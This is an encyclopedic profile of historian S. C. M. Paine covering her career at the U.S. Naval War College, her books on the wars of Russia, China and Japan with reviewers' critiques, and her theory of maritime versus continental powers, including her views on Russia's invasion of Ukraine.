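# Sarah C. M. Paine: historian of Asian wars and grand strategy

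## Training, languages and a career at the Naval War College

Sarah Crosby Mallory Paine (born 1957), who publishes as S. C. M. Paine, is an American historian of Russia, China and Japan. She taught strategy from 2000 to 2025 at the U.S. Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, a graduate school for serving officers, and is now professor emerita there. Historians know her for four books on the wars and rivalries of East Asia. A much larger audience, many of them in technology, found her through interviews and lectures with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

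Her central subject is grand strategy, which she defined in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Sarah C. M. Paine — Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*, as the "integration of all relevant instruments of national power" to reach a country's goals. These instruments are the means a state can use on others, such as diplomacy, money, trade, information and armed force, and they correspond roughly to the portfolios in a Western cabinet. Her example of a country that stopped coordinating them is Japan. She contrasts the Meiji reformers of the late nineteenth century with later leaders, who by the Second World War relied mainly on the armed forces. Assassins had killed civilian leaders, and the men in charge ignored a finance minister who warned that the country could not afford what they were doing.

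Patel objected that governments consist of factions and ambitious individuals, so "the strategy of a country" may be a fiction. Paine answered with an example she had found in Dwight Eisenhower's presidential papers. Eisenhower would bring in everyone with a stake in a decision, have them recommend different courses and argue against one another, and then choose one course or combine several. In her account, a government arrives at a strategy through this kind of argument between factions. That makes grand strategy a standard for judging governments more than a description of how they usually behave. It is also compatible with Patel's point, since Japan's failure of strategy was that one faction silenced the others.

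### Russia, then China, then Japan

Paine earned her Harvard degree in Latin American studies in 1979, though none of her four single-author books deals with that region. She then earned a master's in international affairs at Columbia in 1984, a master's in Russian at Middlebury College in 1989 and a doctorate in history at Columbia in 1993. Her doctoral research on Russia and China took ten years, five of which she spent doing research and studying languages in China, Taiwan, Russia, Japan and Australia.

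Paine told Patel that, growing up at the height of the Cold War, she kept hearing that the Russians were evil and thought she would learn more about them. She studied China next, then added Japan when she realised it was mixed up in relations between the two. Her brother described her early choices as "two countries in the breakdown lane".

This education was expensive, and Cold War funding helped pay for it. Paine recalls large American programmes for studying the Soviet Union that no longer exist. She held two Fulbright fellowships, two Hoover Institution fellowships under Title VIII, a federal scheme for research on the Soviet Union and its neighbours, and others from Japan, Taiwan and Australia. By her own count, she has lived for a year in the Soviet Union, a year in the People's Republic of China, and three years each in Japan and Taiwan, with the time in Japan and Taiwan spread over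 her career. The U.S. Naval War College's *Endowed and Named Chairs and Professors Catalog* (2025) lists ten years of research experience, including time in Australia and Britain.

Paine justifies this effort by pointing to a fault she finds especially common among Americans, which she calls half-court tennis. They watch only their own side of the net, so they cannot explain where the balls come from. A sound decision requires an accurate view of both sides, and for a historian that means reading what the other side wrote. She suggests a thirty-second test for any book on foreign affairs, which is to check whether the bibliography includes sources in the languages of the countries concerned. She points out that nobody would respect a book about the United States that cited nothing in English. The test can only rule books out, since citing foreign-language sources does not prove good judgement.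 Her own work passes it, as the notes to *The Wars for Asia* cite sources in Russian, Japanese and Chinese. She does not claim great fluency, and describes reading slowly, with large dictionaries, and making "bad spelling errors in numerous languages".

### Moscow and the archives

Paine spent the 1988–89 academic year in Moscow, while Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were under way. She described the year more than three decades later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sarah Paine*, a lecture and conversation on why Russia lost the Cold War, and mostly recalled the food. She once counted about 77 different items on sale in a supermarket, where the smell of rotten meat nearly knocked her out. Russians laughed at her when she could not work out how to buy sour cream. Customers had to bring their own glass jar, which someone behind the counter filled with a dirty ladle.

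She got good at making borscht. She couldn't afford meat, so she bought bones at the peasant market with hard currency. The beets were Soviet and very good. The canned tomatoes came from Romania and the apples from Hungary. The apples were increasingly rotten as the winter went on. She also bought Polish caramel as food because it was edible.

A classmate arranged for Paine to speak English with a Moscow family for an hour a week in exchange for a proper meal. The family most wanted a video recorder, which the diplomatic store sold for foreign currency. Paine used some of her small supply to buy them an overpriced one, and she ate with them for the rest of the year. The family could now watch Western films. Russians who saw such films would gasp at things no American would notice, such as the fruit section of a grocery store behind a running fugitive. Paine draws conclusions about the Soviet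 economy from details like these. She takes the glass jar as a sign that Soviet industry had missed the plastics revolution, as it later missed the computer revolution, and she thinks the video recorder let ordinary people compare their lives with those in the West.

Paine's memories are limited evidence. She calls herself a "sample size of one", and some of her most striking examples are second-hand. Acquaintances told her of hospitals outside Moscow without running water, and of taking a child with a cut hand to a clinic that had no thread for stitches. Paine uses these accounts as a reason to distrust the existing figures for Soviet output, though they provide no figure of their own. When Patel reasoned from Soviet growth rates and shares of national income, she replied that she had real problems with the statistics. He had himself asked how anyone could compare a rotten Soviet potato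 with one from Idaho, and she said the planners would have compared them by the pound.

Paine recalls that the educated people she knew in the big cities were exuberant. They expected a full democracy, were at last free to learn their own history, and had little idea of the work and legal groundwork that a market economy requires. She does not claim to know what people expected in the countryside, which was much poorer. She herself thought trouble was coming, but attributes this to an American habit of always expecting disaster.

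In the spring of 1989 she watched the Tiananmen demonstrations on Soviet television, which had crews in Beijing because Gorbachev was visiting. Her year in China came after the crackdown, later than she had planned. She remembers armoured trucks all around Beijing University to keep the students down.

In Moscow, Paine worked in the foreign ministry's records, but only those from the tsarist period. In China, she used the Qing dynasty's archives, but those of the Nationalists, who governed before the Communists, were much harder to get into. Japan's military and foreign ministry papers were available up to the Second World War but sparse after it. She likes to justify archival research with Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns," arguing that historians go to archives to find out what they did not know enough to ask about.

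By 2023 Russia and China had closed those archives, and Paine told Patel that a researcher who went to Russia now would be arrested. For about ten years she had instead spent two months each summer in American presidential archives, including those of Truman, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush. At the time of the interview she was in Britain, reading government papers from 1917 to 1945 for a study of the Cold War. She chose 1917 because she holds that the Cold War began that year, when the Bolsheviks declared war on the capitalist order. She also holds that British officials noticed this well before American ones did.

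The closures make Paine's own tennis standard harder to meet, because a history built on papers in Washington and London shows the Soviet Union from its opponents' side of the net. She partly compensates by using the testimony of Soviet officials. Her lecture on the end of the Cold War quotes Gorbachev's aides, his foreign minister, a Soviet ambassador and two marshals on why their country collapsed.

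### Teaching officers to argue

Rear Admiral Stephen Luce founded the Naval War College in 1884, believing that officers could be taught principles of strategy drawn from the history of naval war. The Strategy and Policy Department, where Paine spent her whole career at the college, still follows that idea in its professional military education, the graduate schooling of serving officers. Students arrive in mid-career, mostly in their thirties and forties, and many have already held command. The U.S. Naval War College's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Launches New Academic Year* reported 477 students at the opening of the academic year in 2026, drawn from all six branches of the armed forces and from federal agencies, with 104 officers and officials from allied and partner nations.

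Paine described the department's teaching method in *Sally Paine ’75*, a profile in Milton Magazine, her old school's alumni magazine. Half the teachers were serving officers, and the other half were civilians with doctorates in history, political science or government, ranging from classicists to specialists in terrorism and intelligence. An officer and a civilian always taught together. Students used case studies of past wars to prepare for decisions of their own.

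The college borrowed the individual tutorial from Oxford and Cambridge as part of a 1972 reform by its president, Admiral Stansfield Turner. A student presents a thesis and the argument for it, then sets out the counter-argument and rebuts it. The tutor raises further counter-arguments, which the student must also answer. Officers used to giving orders therefore have to argue against their own position. Paine also uses this form outside the classroom. She opens her Cold War lecture with the claim that Ronald Reagan's arms build-up defeated the Soviet Union, then goes through the rival explanations one by one. She admired a similar approach in Eisenhower's meetings.

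Paine declines to say whether the teaching changes how wars are fought. When Patel suggested that she must believe in a pipeline from scholarship to command, she replied that she had no idea about that. She said the college assigns the reading and makes students think through the questions, and anyone who wants to know what influenced them later should ask them. Her modesty is justified, because a graduate's decisions twenty years later have too many causes to give a seminar much of the credit or blame.

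Paine joined the department as an associate professor in 2000 and became a full professor in 2006. She was the first William S. Sims University Professor of History and Grand Strategy, holding the chair from 2014 to 2025. Sims, an admiral of the First World War, was twice president of the college and brought the British naval theorist Julian Corbett into its curriculum. Paine was also Ernest J. King Professor of Maritime History, a chair named after the fleet admiral of the Second World War. It is the college's oldest named professorship and was first filled in 1952. In January 2025 the U.S. Naval War College listed her as the holder of both chairs, but did not say when she had taken up the King chair. The titles are mainly honours, though a named professor could draw up to $3,000 a year for professional development.

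Paine retired in 2025. *The Hegseth Grenade* (Rubel, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Naval War College's students and faculty that military schools had become too heavily civilian. He also issued a memorandum containing 33 directives that took effect immediately, according to *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026).

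Robert Rubel, an emeritus professor at Newport, makes a criticism that bears more directly on the method Paine taught. He thinks highly of the faculty but argues that the curriculum's structure is more than fifty years old and stops the college from doing what made its name before 1941, when students and staff repeatedly played out a war with Japan and the navy learned from the results. Rubel would make exploratory wargames a central part of the course. Wargames and tutorials train some of the same habits, since students face an opponent in both. But a game can explore a war that nobody has yet fought, while a historical case offers a known outcome and rich evidence about its causes.

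### Work with Bruce Elleman

Paine has done much of her work with her husband, Bruce A. Elleman, a historian of China who was also on the college's faculty. They wrote a textbook, *Modern China: Continuity and Change, 1644 to the Present* (2010), which begins in the year the Qing dynasty took Beijing. They have also edited a series of books on naval operations. By the start of 2025, Paine had co-edited six naval volumes and edited a collection on nation building alone, and she was planning further works on convoys, bases and air power.

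The naval books also use the case method, and each collects historical examples of one kind of operation. Their subjects include blockade, which closes an enemy's ports and coasts to shipping; commerce raiding, which attacks the merchant ships that carry an enemy's trade; coalition warfare, in which navies fight alongside allies; and expeditionary warfare, in which a country sends forces across the sea to fight in a distant theatre. The series gives little attention to great fleet battles and concentrates on slower ways of using sea power against an enemy, through trade, allies and access.

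Paine recommended the series to Patel's listeners as a guide to the maritime foundations of American security, though she said of its case studies, "They're not fun reads." She singled out the volume on expeditionary warfare, which covers peripheral operations, or campaigns away from the main front. She described such operations as "what we do". An American expedition has to cross an ocean, but the same ocean keeps most enemies at a distance, so the United States can usually decide whether to enter a war. Paine regards that decision as a major point of strategy. A country that forgets it has the choice, and acts as if it had dangerous neighbours on land, is liable to fight unnecessary wars. The case studies supply material for her larger argument about maritime and continental powers.

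Paine's largest collaboration is *The Routledge Handbook of the Second World War in the Pacific*, which she edited with Sheehan, Tangredi and other colleagues from the college. It has 54 chapters over 560 pages, in five parts that run from the origins of the war to its legacies. Much like the department's classrooms, the editorial team combines civilian historians with a former carrier pilot, a retired navy captain and a retired army colonel. The choice of authors addresses the complaint about half-court tennis. Japanese and American writers share several chapters, including the one on Midway, and a Japanese historian covers the war in China. Other contributors cover Malaya, the Dutch East Indies and the Indian National Army, which fought on Japan's side against the British. One chapter applies Paine's definition of grand strategy to how the belligerents mobilised and combined their instruments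 of national power. Paine wrote the opening chapter, on the underlying and immediate causes of the war, and co-wrote the last, on the Pacific War in the movies, with Richard J. Norton.

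## Her books on the wars of Russia, China and Japan

Paine has written four books on her own, which together cover Russia, China and Japan from the 1850s to 1949. The first three appeared in roughly the order of the events they describe, and the fourth covers most of the same period from Japan's perspective.

### The Russo-Chinese frontier

*Imperial Rivals* (1996), a revised version of her doctoral thesis, begins with the treaties of 1858 and 1860, in which China ceded to Russia a large territory north of the Amur river and east of the Ussuri. Paine asks how Russia expanded so far while China declined. She also examines Russia's failure to keep political and economic control of its gains, which the publisher's summary calls a paradox. She used Qing records in Beijing and Taipei, Russian foreign ministry papers, the Bakhmeteff Archive in New York and a very few Japanese foreign ministry documents.

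The usual explanation for the treaties is Chinese weakness, since the Qing were then fighting the Taiping rebellion, a vast civil war. According to Eva-Maria Stolberg's review of *Imperial Rivals* (1998), Paine adds ignorance as a cause, having found that the Qing negotiators had only a vague idea of the geography of the north. Although the ruling dynasty was Manchu and came from this region, its officials did not recognise the names of the Argun and Ussuri rivers. In 1689 the Kangxi emperor had beaten the Russians in the field and then negotiated a favourable treaty at Nerchinsk. Nearly two centuries of assimilation had made his successors forget both their homeland and the threat from the north. Russia could therefore claim to be annexing no man's land, and St Petersburg approved seizures that Cossacks had already made.

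Paine then covers three later disputes. Russia occupied the Ili valley in Xinjiang in 1871 and returned most of it ten years later. It pushed into Manchuria from 1896 until Japan defeated it in 1905, and it competed with China for Outer Mongolia after 1911. In all three, both sides cared less about the exact border than about spheres of influence. Stolberg found her division of the history into four phases convincing and called the book by far the most detailed study of the quarrel.

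Stolberg complained that Paine focuses on the capitals. Nikolai Muravyov, the governor-general of Eastern Siberia, pursued his own policy and forced the central government to keep up. Stolberg argues that regional elites in Siberia continued to do this until the empire fell. Paine says little about them, their Chinese counterparts, or the Mongols and Turkic peoples who lived on the disputed land. Paine's sources partly explain the gap, because foreign ministry files mostly record what diplomats told one another. But the criticism also affects her explanation, because if local officials drove Russian expansion, better maps in Beijing might not have stopped it.

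The book won the 1997 Barbara Jelavich Book Prize, as listed in *Past Winners of the Barbara Jelavich Book Prize* by ASEEES, the American association for Slavic, East European and Eurasian studies. According to ASEEES's *Barbara Jelavich Book Prize*, the award goes to a distinguished monograph on southeastern Europe or the Habsburg lands since 1600, or on Ottoman or Russian diplomatic history in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Paine's book falls in the last category, and Stolberg also classed it as diplomatic history, of a traditional kind but worth reading.

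### The war of 1894–1895

Paine learned Japanese for her next book, *The Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895: Perceptions, Power, and Primacy* (2003). The war began over Korea, which China regarded as a tributary. When a peasant rebellion broke out there, the Korean court asked China for help, and Japan used the occasion to send a large force of its own.

Paine summarised the campaign in an essay for a 2017 conference, printed in Herman and Libby's *Asian Shadows*. Within three days in mid-September 1894, Japan drove the Chinese army from Pyongyang and defeated the Chinese fleet in the Battle of the Yalu. The Chinese navy then avoided battle, which left Japan in command of the sea. Over the winter the Japanese army took the naval base at Port Arthur from the land, and the army and navy together destroyed the remaining Chinese ships at Weihaiwei. By September Japan had already achieved its original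 aim of getting China out of Korea. Paine reads the winter campaign as an attempt to settle the postwar balance of power, and she thinks it ended Chinese naval power for a century.

She argues more broadly that the war overturned the order of East Asia. Japan replaced China as the leading regional power, the Qing dynasty declined faster, and Western views of both countries changed permanently.

That last point is why she used contemporary newspapers so much. A newspaper from 1894 records what its readers could know that week and what they expected to happen. A run of them can show when foreign observers stopped seeing China as the stronger side. This mattered because governments chose their allies and pressed their demands partly according to who looked strong. Newspapers are weaker evidence of what happened on a battlefield or in a cabinet room. Reporters depended on armies for access, and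 Paine counts public diplomacy among the reasons Japan won its early wars. A flattering report on Japanese troops may therefore be better evidence of how Japan handled the press than of how the troops behaved. Paine also read Chinese and Japanese secondary works, which gave her some check on the reporting.

Reviewers in the field liked the book. Theodore Cook, in *The Journal of Military History*, wrote that Paine had exhausted the English-language sources and answered a call for a thorough history of the war. David Wright, in *The International History Review*, praised her for examining "face", the Chinese concern with public standing, which earlier authors had neglected. Katherine Reist recommended the book in *China Review International* but noticed an apparent slip. Paine dates the Guangxu emperor's death to the day after the Empress Dowager Cixi's, while most accounts date it to the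 day before. Both died in 1908, so the apparent slip does not affect the argument about the war.

Shin Kawashima, a historian at the University of Tokyo whose paper appears alongside Paine's in Herman and Libby, disagrees more substantially. He accepts that 1895 was a turning point, because the peace treaty made an equal relationship unequal. But he disputes the picture of a decaying empire beaten by a modern state, since China had the stronger navy in the 1880s and was pursuing modern military and foreign policies of its own. He also does not think the war set the two countries on a path to enmity. More than 10,000 Chinese students went to study in Japan in the last decade of the Qing, and Kawashima dates the lasting change in Chinese feeling to Japan's demands on China during the First World War. These points do not weaken Paine's claim about the balance of power, but they are a reason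 not to interpret 1895 in light of the later wars.

### Nested wars

The Taipei Times (2013) described *The Wars for Asia, 1911–1949* (2012) as picking up where the book on 1894–1895 left off. It is a more ambitious work. Paine argues that China's civil war, Japan's war in China and the Second World War in the Pacific caused one another, and that treating them as separate subjects, as Western historians usually have, hides this. She describes them as nested wars, a civil war inside a regional war inside a global one. Each had its own causes and aims, but the same armies often fought in more than one of them, so a government that acted to win one war could lose another.

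The chapters of *The Wars for Asia* therefore begin with what Japan, China and Russia each feared and wanted up to 1936, then go back to 1911 to tell the story. The book is heavily researched. A library record of the 2014 printing lists about a hundred pages of notes and more than fifty of bibliography.

The civil war came first. The 1911 revolution ended the Qing dynasty but did not establish a working government, and by the 1920s northern warlords were fighting one another in shifting coalitions. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists marched north between 1926 and 1928 and united the country in name. Chiang then faced four attempted coups, a major war within his own coalition and a growing Communist rebellion. His campaigns drove the Communists out of the south on the retreat known as the Long March. Paine compares the whole period to earlier gaps between Chinese dynasties, when rivals fought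 until one won the right to rule.

This disorder drew in Japan, which depended on trade with China, had invested heavily in Manchuria and feared that Russia would fill the vacuum. The Great Depression then closed Western markets to Japanese goods. On 18 September 1931 the Japanese army falsely accused China of blowing up railway track and used the charge as a pretext to occupy Manchuria, an area larger than France and Germany combined. Paine dates the start of the regional war to 1931 rather than the more usual 1937. The Chinese lacked the forces for a conventional defence, so they fought as guerrillas, boycotted Japanese goods and appealed to the League of Nations. Japan left the League, and the Japanese army built up Manchuria as a source of war materials, credited the conquest with Japan's economic recovery and kept pushing south.

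A decision by Stalin shows how a move in one war could change the others. After Hitler came to power in 1933, the Soviet Union faced hostile governments to its west and east. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists had each secretly asked Stalin for military aid against Japan, but for several years he was not interested. On 25 November 1936, Japan and Germany signed the Anti-Comintern Pact against the Soviet Union. Within a month, by Paine's account, Moscow had brokered a truce in the Chinese civil war so that both sides could fight Japan.

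Japan had promised massive retaliation if the Nationalists and Communists joined forces. When Chinese and Japanese troops clashed near Beijing on 7 July 1937, neither government backed down, and the fighting spread across central and southern China. Both Chinese parties had expected Soviet troops as well as supplies, but the troops never came. The Japanese army was stuck in China, and the Soviet Union never had to fight Germany and Japan at the same time. The truce in the civil war had thus enlarged the regional war, which shaped the global war before it began. Japan mainly targeted the Nationalist government, so years of fighting weakened the Communists' chief rival in the civil war.

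Paine describes this as Stalin's script, which may give him too much credit. Others were also pressing for a truce. In December 1936 two of Chiang's own commanders detained him at Xi'an and demanded that he stop fighting the Communists. Japan had also expanded its aims in China on its own. After an army revolt in Tokyo in February 1936, it went from seeking recognition of its puppet state in Manchuria to seeking the removal of Chiang's government. Stalin clearly gained from what followed, but that does not prove that he foresaw it. In the introduction to the conference volume, Arthur Herman goes further than Paine and says that China provoked the clash of July 1937. Her argument is about why the clash became a war, so it does not depend on who started it.

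The third war began on 7–8 December 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Western possessions across the Pacific. Paine treats these attacks as a peripheral strategy, meant to cut off foreign aid to China. On this reading, China was still Japan's main front, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, where most American accounts begin, to finish a war already ten years old. Japan had other motives too. Edward Drea, a historian of the Japanese army, shows in the same conference volume that Japan had planned for a war with the United States since the 1920s. Japan also wanted the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, which is compatible with Paine's argument because the war in China was using up Japan's resources.

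Japan's defeat in 1945 ended two of the wars and left the Nationalists weak. The last phase of the civil war began in Manchuria, where the Communists had Soviet supplies, and by 1949 they had won the mainland. Japan had justified its policy as a fight against communism, but it had done much to bring a Communist government to power in China.

Specialists disagreed about how new her argument was. Diana Lary, a historian of wartime China, called *The Wars for Asia* an original and "long-overdue reinterpretation". A reviewer in Kobe admired the multilingual research but thought the thesis followed a wider fashion for "long wars". In Japan, historians on the academic left had long written of a fifteen-year war that began in 1931. The same reviewer warned about hindsight, saying that a few officers may have seen a straight line from Manchuria to war with the United States, but senior diplomats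 and civilian leaders did not.

The idea of nested wars partly answers this charge, because it gives each war its own causes and allows for decisions that could have gone differently, such as the truce of 1936. The starting date of 1931 is easier to attack, because a local truce in 1933 quietened the fighting for some time. In StrategyPage's *China at War, 1911-1949*, A. A. Nofi recommended the book but kept to 1937. He also noted that some of its surprises, above all a higher opinion of Chiang as a war leader, reflect recent work by other historians of China. Hans van de Ven later combined the same subjects but used different dates, examining the struggle for power within China during the war of 1937–1945 and then up to 1953, according to the Asian Review of Books' *China at War*.

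The Kobe reviewer also thought Paine knew China better than Japan. He said she treated the Japanese army and navy as if each were united, when factions in both fought over policy towards China. He also wanted a conclusion that drew the arguments together instead of a series of short biographies.

*The Wars for Asia* won the 2012 PROSE award for European and world history (PROSE Awards, *2012 Winners*). The Association of American Publishers gives these awards, judged by a panel of experts, to publishers of professional and scholarly works that have advanced their fields. The book was also one of twelve longlisted for the 2013 Lionel Gelber Prize, which the prize's *Twelve Books That Will Change the Way You Think About International Affairs* (2013) describes as an award for the world's best non-fiction book in English on foreign affairs. The prize is meant for books that deepen public debate,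 so the longlisting suggests an appeal beyond specialists. The book did not make the shortlist of five announced two weeks later (Lionel Gelber Prize, 2013).

### Japan's rise and defeat

*The Japanese Empire* (2017) is much shorter, at about 220 pages, and covers Japan, which the Kobe reviewer thought Paine knew less well. Paine asks how the model developing country of the early twentieth century had become the pariah of Asia by 1945. The book is a survey, and its chapter bibliographies consist mainly of English-language scholarship and translations. It would not do especially well on her own thirty-second test, but it draws on her earlier research, and Louis Perez of Illinois State University praised its summaries of Japanese sources.

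The Japanese reformers who took power in 1868 sent missions abroad and concluded that Western strength came from institutions as well as machines. Paine divides their strategy into two phases, domestic reform and then empire-building. In the first phase they introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, conscription in 1873, a central bank in 1882, a cabinet in 1885 and a constitution in 1889. These reforms removed the excuse for treaties that exempted Westerners from Japanese law, and Britain agreed to revise its treaty in 1894. Japan fired on the Chinese within ten days of that agreement, which began the second phase.

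The war with Russia came ten years later. Russia had occupied Manchuria in 1900 and would not accept a bargain that left Korea to Japan. In Paine's account, Japan's victory depended not just on fighting but on an alliance with Britain, foreign loans, a mediator to end the war, and a record of following international law that gave other powers no reason to intervene. By the last great land battle, at Mukden, Japan had run out of soldiers while Russia was still sending more.

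Japanese officers remembered only the battles. They should have learned from the assaults on Port Arthur that no army could sustain many more like them, but they concluded that willpower had beaten superior resources. They also missed how badly their opponents had fought. Neither China nor Russia had made a serious stand at the river crossings and mountain passes, or deliberately drawn the Japanese inland to stretch their supply lines. Paine calls them "cooperative adversaries", and Japan could not count on meeting such enemies again.

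Her other explanation is institutional. In the Meiji period about nine elder statesmen, the *genrō*, settled policy among themselves. The constitution did not mention them, nor did it define the powers of the prime minister or the cabinet. Itō Hirobumi, who wrote the constitution, favoured civilian control of the armed forces, but Yamagata Aritomo, who built the army, outlived him and filled the government with his protégés. Once the *genrō* had died, nobody could make the army, the navy and the civilian ministries follow one plan.

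Some officials saw the danger, and in this book Paine describes many of the factions missing from the earlier one. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō argued that a war with the United States was impossible because Japan could borrow the money only from the United States. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, brought Japan out of the Depression and then tried to hold down military spending, which still grew from 27 per cent of the government budget in 1931 to 46 per cent in 1936. Soldiers murdered him in the revolt of February 1936, and Paine dates army rule from that day. She thinks the army's worst mistake was to treat Japan, an island nation that depended on trade, as a continental power. This judgement is part of her wider theory of maritime and continental states.

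Michael Green, reviewing *The Japanese Empire*, pointed out that this thesis was not new. Kōsaka Masataka had made the case in the 1960s and Iokibe Makoto more recently, and Hayashi Shihei had anticipated it in the eighteenth century. Green put more value on Paine's comparison of Japan's wars, in which she applies the same questions to each, and he expected to use the book in his courses. David Stoffey, in *Charged Affairs*, thought the contrast between peaceful maritime powers and warlike continental ones was too simple, and cited the Congress of Vienna as an example of continental powers making peace.

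In Herman and Libby, Drea asks the harder question of whether Tokyo's policies were any more disjointed than those of the other great powers between the wars. A study of one country cannot settle that. Paine's comparison of Japan with its own past is more convincing, but the earlier and later leaders were not entirely different. The Meiji leaders chose an empire on the mainland, and the officers of the 1930s could claim to be completing their work. Civilians could overreach as well. Katō Takaaki, a civilian foreign minister, drew up the wartime demands that Kawashima blames for turning Chinese opinion against Japan. But the later leaders lost the willingness to stop. Japan gave back the Liaodong peninsula, with Port Arthur, in 1895 when Russia, Germany and France insisted, whereas after 1936 its army set out to overthrow the government of China.

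## Her argument about maritime and continental powers

Paine criticises Japan in the 1930s for behaving like a continental power when it was an island that lived by trade. This criticism comes from a theory she calls her "biggest career takeaway". She told Patel that she had begun by studying Russia and China without realising that they were two of the greatest continental empires in history. At Newport she suddenly had to teach British and American maritime strategy, which she knew little about. She edited the naval books with Elleman partly to learn the subject, and her contrast between maritime and continental powers developed from that work.

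Paine gave an early full version of the argument in *The Strategic Significance of the South China Sea* (2018), a lecture at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. That October she spoke on the same theme at Johns Hopkins, where, according to the Reischauer Center's *China, Russia, and the United States* (2018), she applied the ideas of Sun Tzu and the geopolitical writers Halford Mackinder and Nicholas Spykman to continental security. *Centuries of Security* (2022), a scholarly article in the *Journal of Military History*, compares China, Russia and the United States. In 2023 she contributed a chapter on Japan to *The New Makers of Modern Strategy*. The best-known version of the argument is *By Land or by Sea* (2025), her essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Her view of the United States changed over those years, though the core of the theory hardly did.

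### From geography to world order

In Noahpinion's *Sarah C. Paine*, an email interview with the blogger Noah Smith, Paine defines a maritime power as one that can, if necessary, defend itself primarily by sea, and a continental power as one that cannot. The distinction depends on exposure to invasion, so a country does not change groups by buying a large navy. France is continental despite its long ocean coast because armies have repeatedly crossed its land border, whereas invaders have to cross water to reach Britain.

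This difference shapes armed forces and economies. A state with dangerous neighbours needs a large army, and Paine argues that such states often organised their economies to serve the army rather than merchants. An army stationed at home can also overthrow a government or keep an unpopular one in power. At Hudson, Paine said that a continental empire's army existed mainly to keep the regime in power. Britain, protected by the sea, could keep a small army, spend on a navy and concentrate on getting rich. Trade also gave many people a stake in how the country was run, which in her view encouraged more democratic government.

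Paine argues that successful land empires follow two rules. They avoid wars on two fronts, and they try not to have a great power as a neighbour. So they take on their neighbours one at a time, destabilise the rising ones, absorb the failing ones and keep buffer zones in between. Paine acknowledges that the threats were real and that the method built enormous empires for centuries. But it includes no rule for when to stop. Neighbours eventually realise that the empire is a danger to all of them, so its alliances do not last and it tends to overextend.

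Her model for the maritime alternative is Britain's long fight against Napoleon. At the Naval War College, continental powers are called elephants and maritime powers whales, and Paine presents British strategy as a guide to hunting elephants. The whale keeps its own trade going and blockades the elephant to cut off its supplies. It then "rents" another elephant by paying and arming a continental ally, and opens a secondary front in a place easier to reach by sea than by land, as Britain did in Spain and Portugal. It does not start by attacking the enemy's main army. Napoleon responded by trying to close the continent to British goods, but this hurt France and its allies more than Britain, which had other markets. It also led him to invade Russia, which had kept trading with the British.

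Britain broke the last rule in the First World War, and Paine thinks its decline as the dominant power began there. She illustrates the toll of fighting on the main front with military deaths in the Second World War, which she puts at 8.5 million for Russia, 326,000 for Britain and 295,000 for the United States. Such losses give a country good reason to stay away from the main front if it can, but the maritime way of war then depends heavily on a continental ally that has to fight there.

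The two kinds of state also want different international orders. Continental empires prefer to divide the world into spheres of influence, each with its own law. Maritime powers need safe passage for their trade through waters and ports they do not control, so they want rules that apply to everyone. Paine finds it fitting that Hugo Grotius, whom she credits with founding international law, came from the Dutch Republic, which depended on trade.

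### Why trade overtook conquest

Before industry, land provided both the commodities a ruler could sell and the peasants he could conscript, so conquest brought power. The Industrial Revolution introduced economic growth that compounded from year to year, so a state could now become powerful by letting its wealth grow, and war interrupted that growth. Paine calls territorial war negative-sum because the fighting damages what both sides want, so the winner gains less than the loser loses. Trade can leave both parties better off. She adds in Noahpinion that the spread of nationalism made empires more expensive to hold, since conquered peoples resisted.

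Cheap shipping strengthened the case for trading by sea. According to her Hudson lecture, the shipping container cut the cost of loading a ship from $5.86 a ton to 16 cents. Ships can also sail around trouble, while a railway across Central Asia depends on every country along the line. About 90 per cent of traded goods, by weight, now travel by sea.

Paine's faith in sanctions also rests on compounding. She argues that even porous sanctions, which take a percentage point or two off annual growth, do great damage if they last. She is right about the arithmetic, since after fifty years an economy that grows by 1 per cent a year instead of 3 is about 1.6 times its original size instead of 4.4 times, little more than a third as large as it could have been. Her example, North Korea compared with South Korea, is less convincing as evidence of what sanctions do, because North Korea also has the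 kind of communist economy that she blames for poverty elsewhere.

Paine argues that since 1945, treaties, alliances and bodies such as the United Nations and the predecessor of the World Trade Organization have offered continental states some of the security that an ocean gives. She therefore uses "maritime" to describe both a country's geographic position and a way of conducting policy. Postwar Germany is a continental country that follows maritime rules, while Japan, an island country, followed a continental policy in the 1930s. Geography alone therefore can't explain which policy a country chooses.

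The benefits of this order are also hard to demonstrate. Paine says navies spend most of their time preventing things such as interference with shipping, and she concedes that nobody can prove they prevented anything.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Paine told Patel in 2023 that Vladimir Putin sincerely believes that controlling territory makes him secure. Russia fought Georgia in 2008 and took Crimea and part of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in 2014, and she thinks it faced few consequences for either. The gains were poor, though, because Russia ruined businesses in the Donbas and most of Crimea's tourist trade in acquiring them. She calls the full invasion of 2022 a pivotal error, meaning a decision that makes it impossible to return to the way things were before.

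She explains the error with the idea of death ground, which she takes from Samuel Griffith's translation of Sun Tzu. People are on death ground when the enemy means to kill them whatever they do. Fighting is their only chance of survival, even if a poor one, so they become formidable opponents. Her precedent is also Ukrainian. She says Ukrainians at first welcomed the Germans in the Second World War because they had lived through Stalin's famine and could not imagine anything worse, but the Nazis then made them dig their own mass graves.

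She sees the same change after 2014. Ukraine had a very corrupt government, and its people disagreed about whether to lean towards Russia. Russian forces then levelled apartment buildings in the east, where people had been most loyal to Moscow, and this ended the idea of coexistence. Putin meant to absorb Ukraine but was instead forging its national identity. Paine thinks Japan did much the same for China in the 1930s.

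Patel asked why the American firebombing of Tokyo, which killed about 84,000 people in one night, had not put the Japanese on death ground. Paine said she did not know, then suggested that they were exhausted after fighting since 1931 and eventually realised that the United States did not intend to exterminate them. If so, death ground depends more on what people believe about the enemy's intentions than on how many people the enemy has killed. That makes the concept difficult to use for prediction, because often the best evidence that people believe they have no choice is that they keep fighting.

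He also turned her tennis metaphor against her, asking whether the West had ignored Russia's side of the net when it expanded NATO. Paine replied that the countries between Russia and the West matter too. They desperately wanted to join because of what Russia had done to them, and she thought they were right to expect more of the same. She said the West had also tried to bring Russia in by buying its energy, hoping it would spend the money on roads and better business laws.

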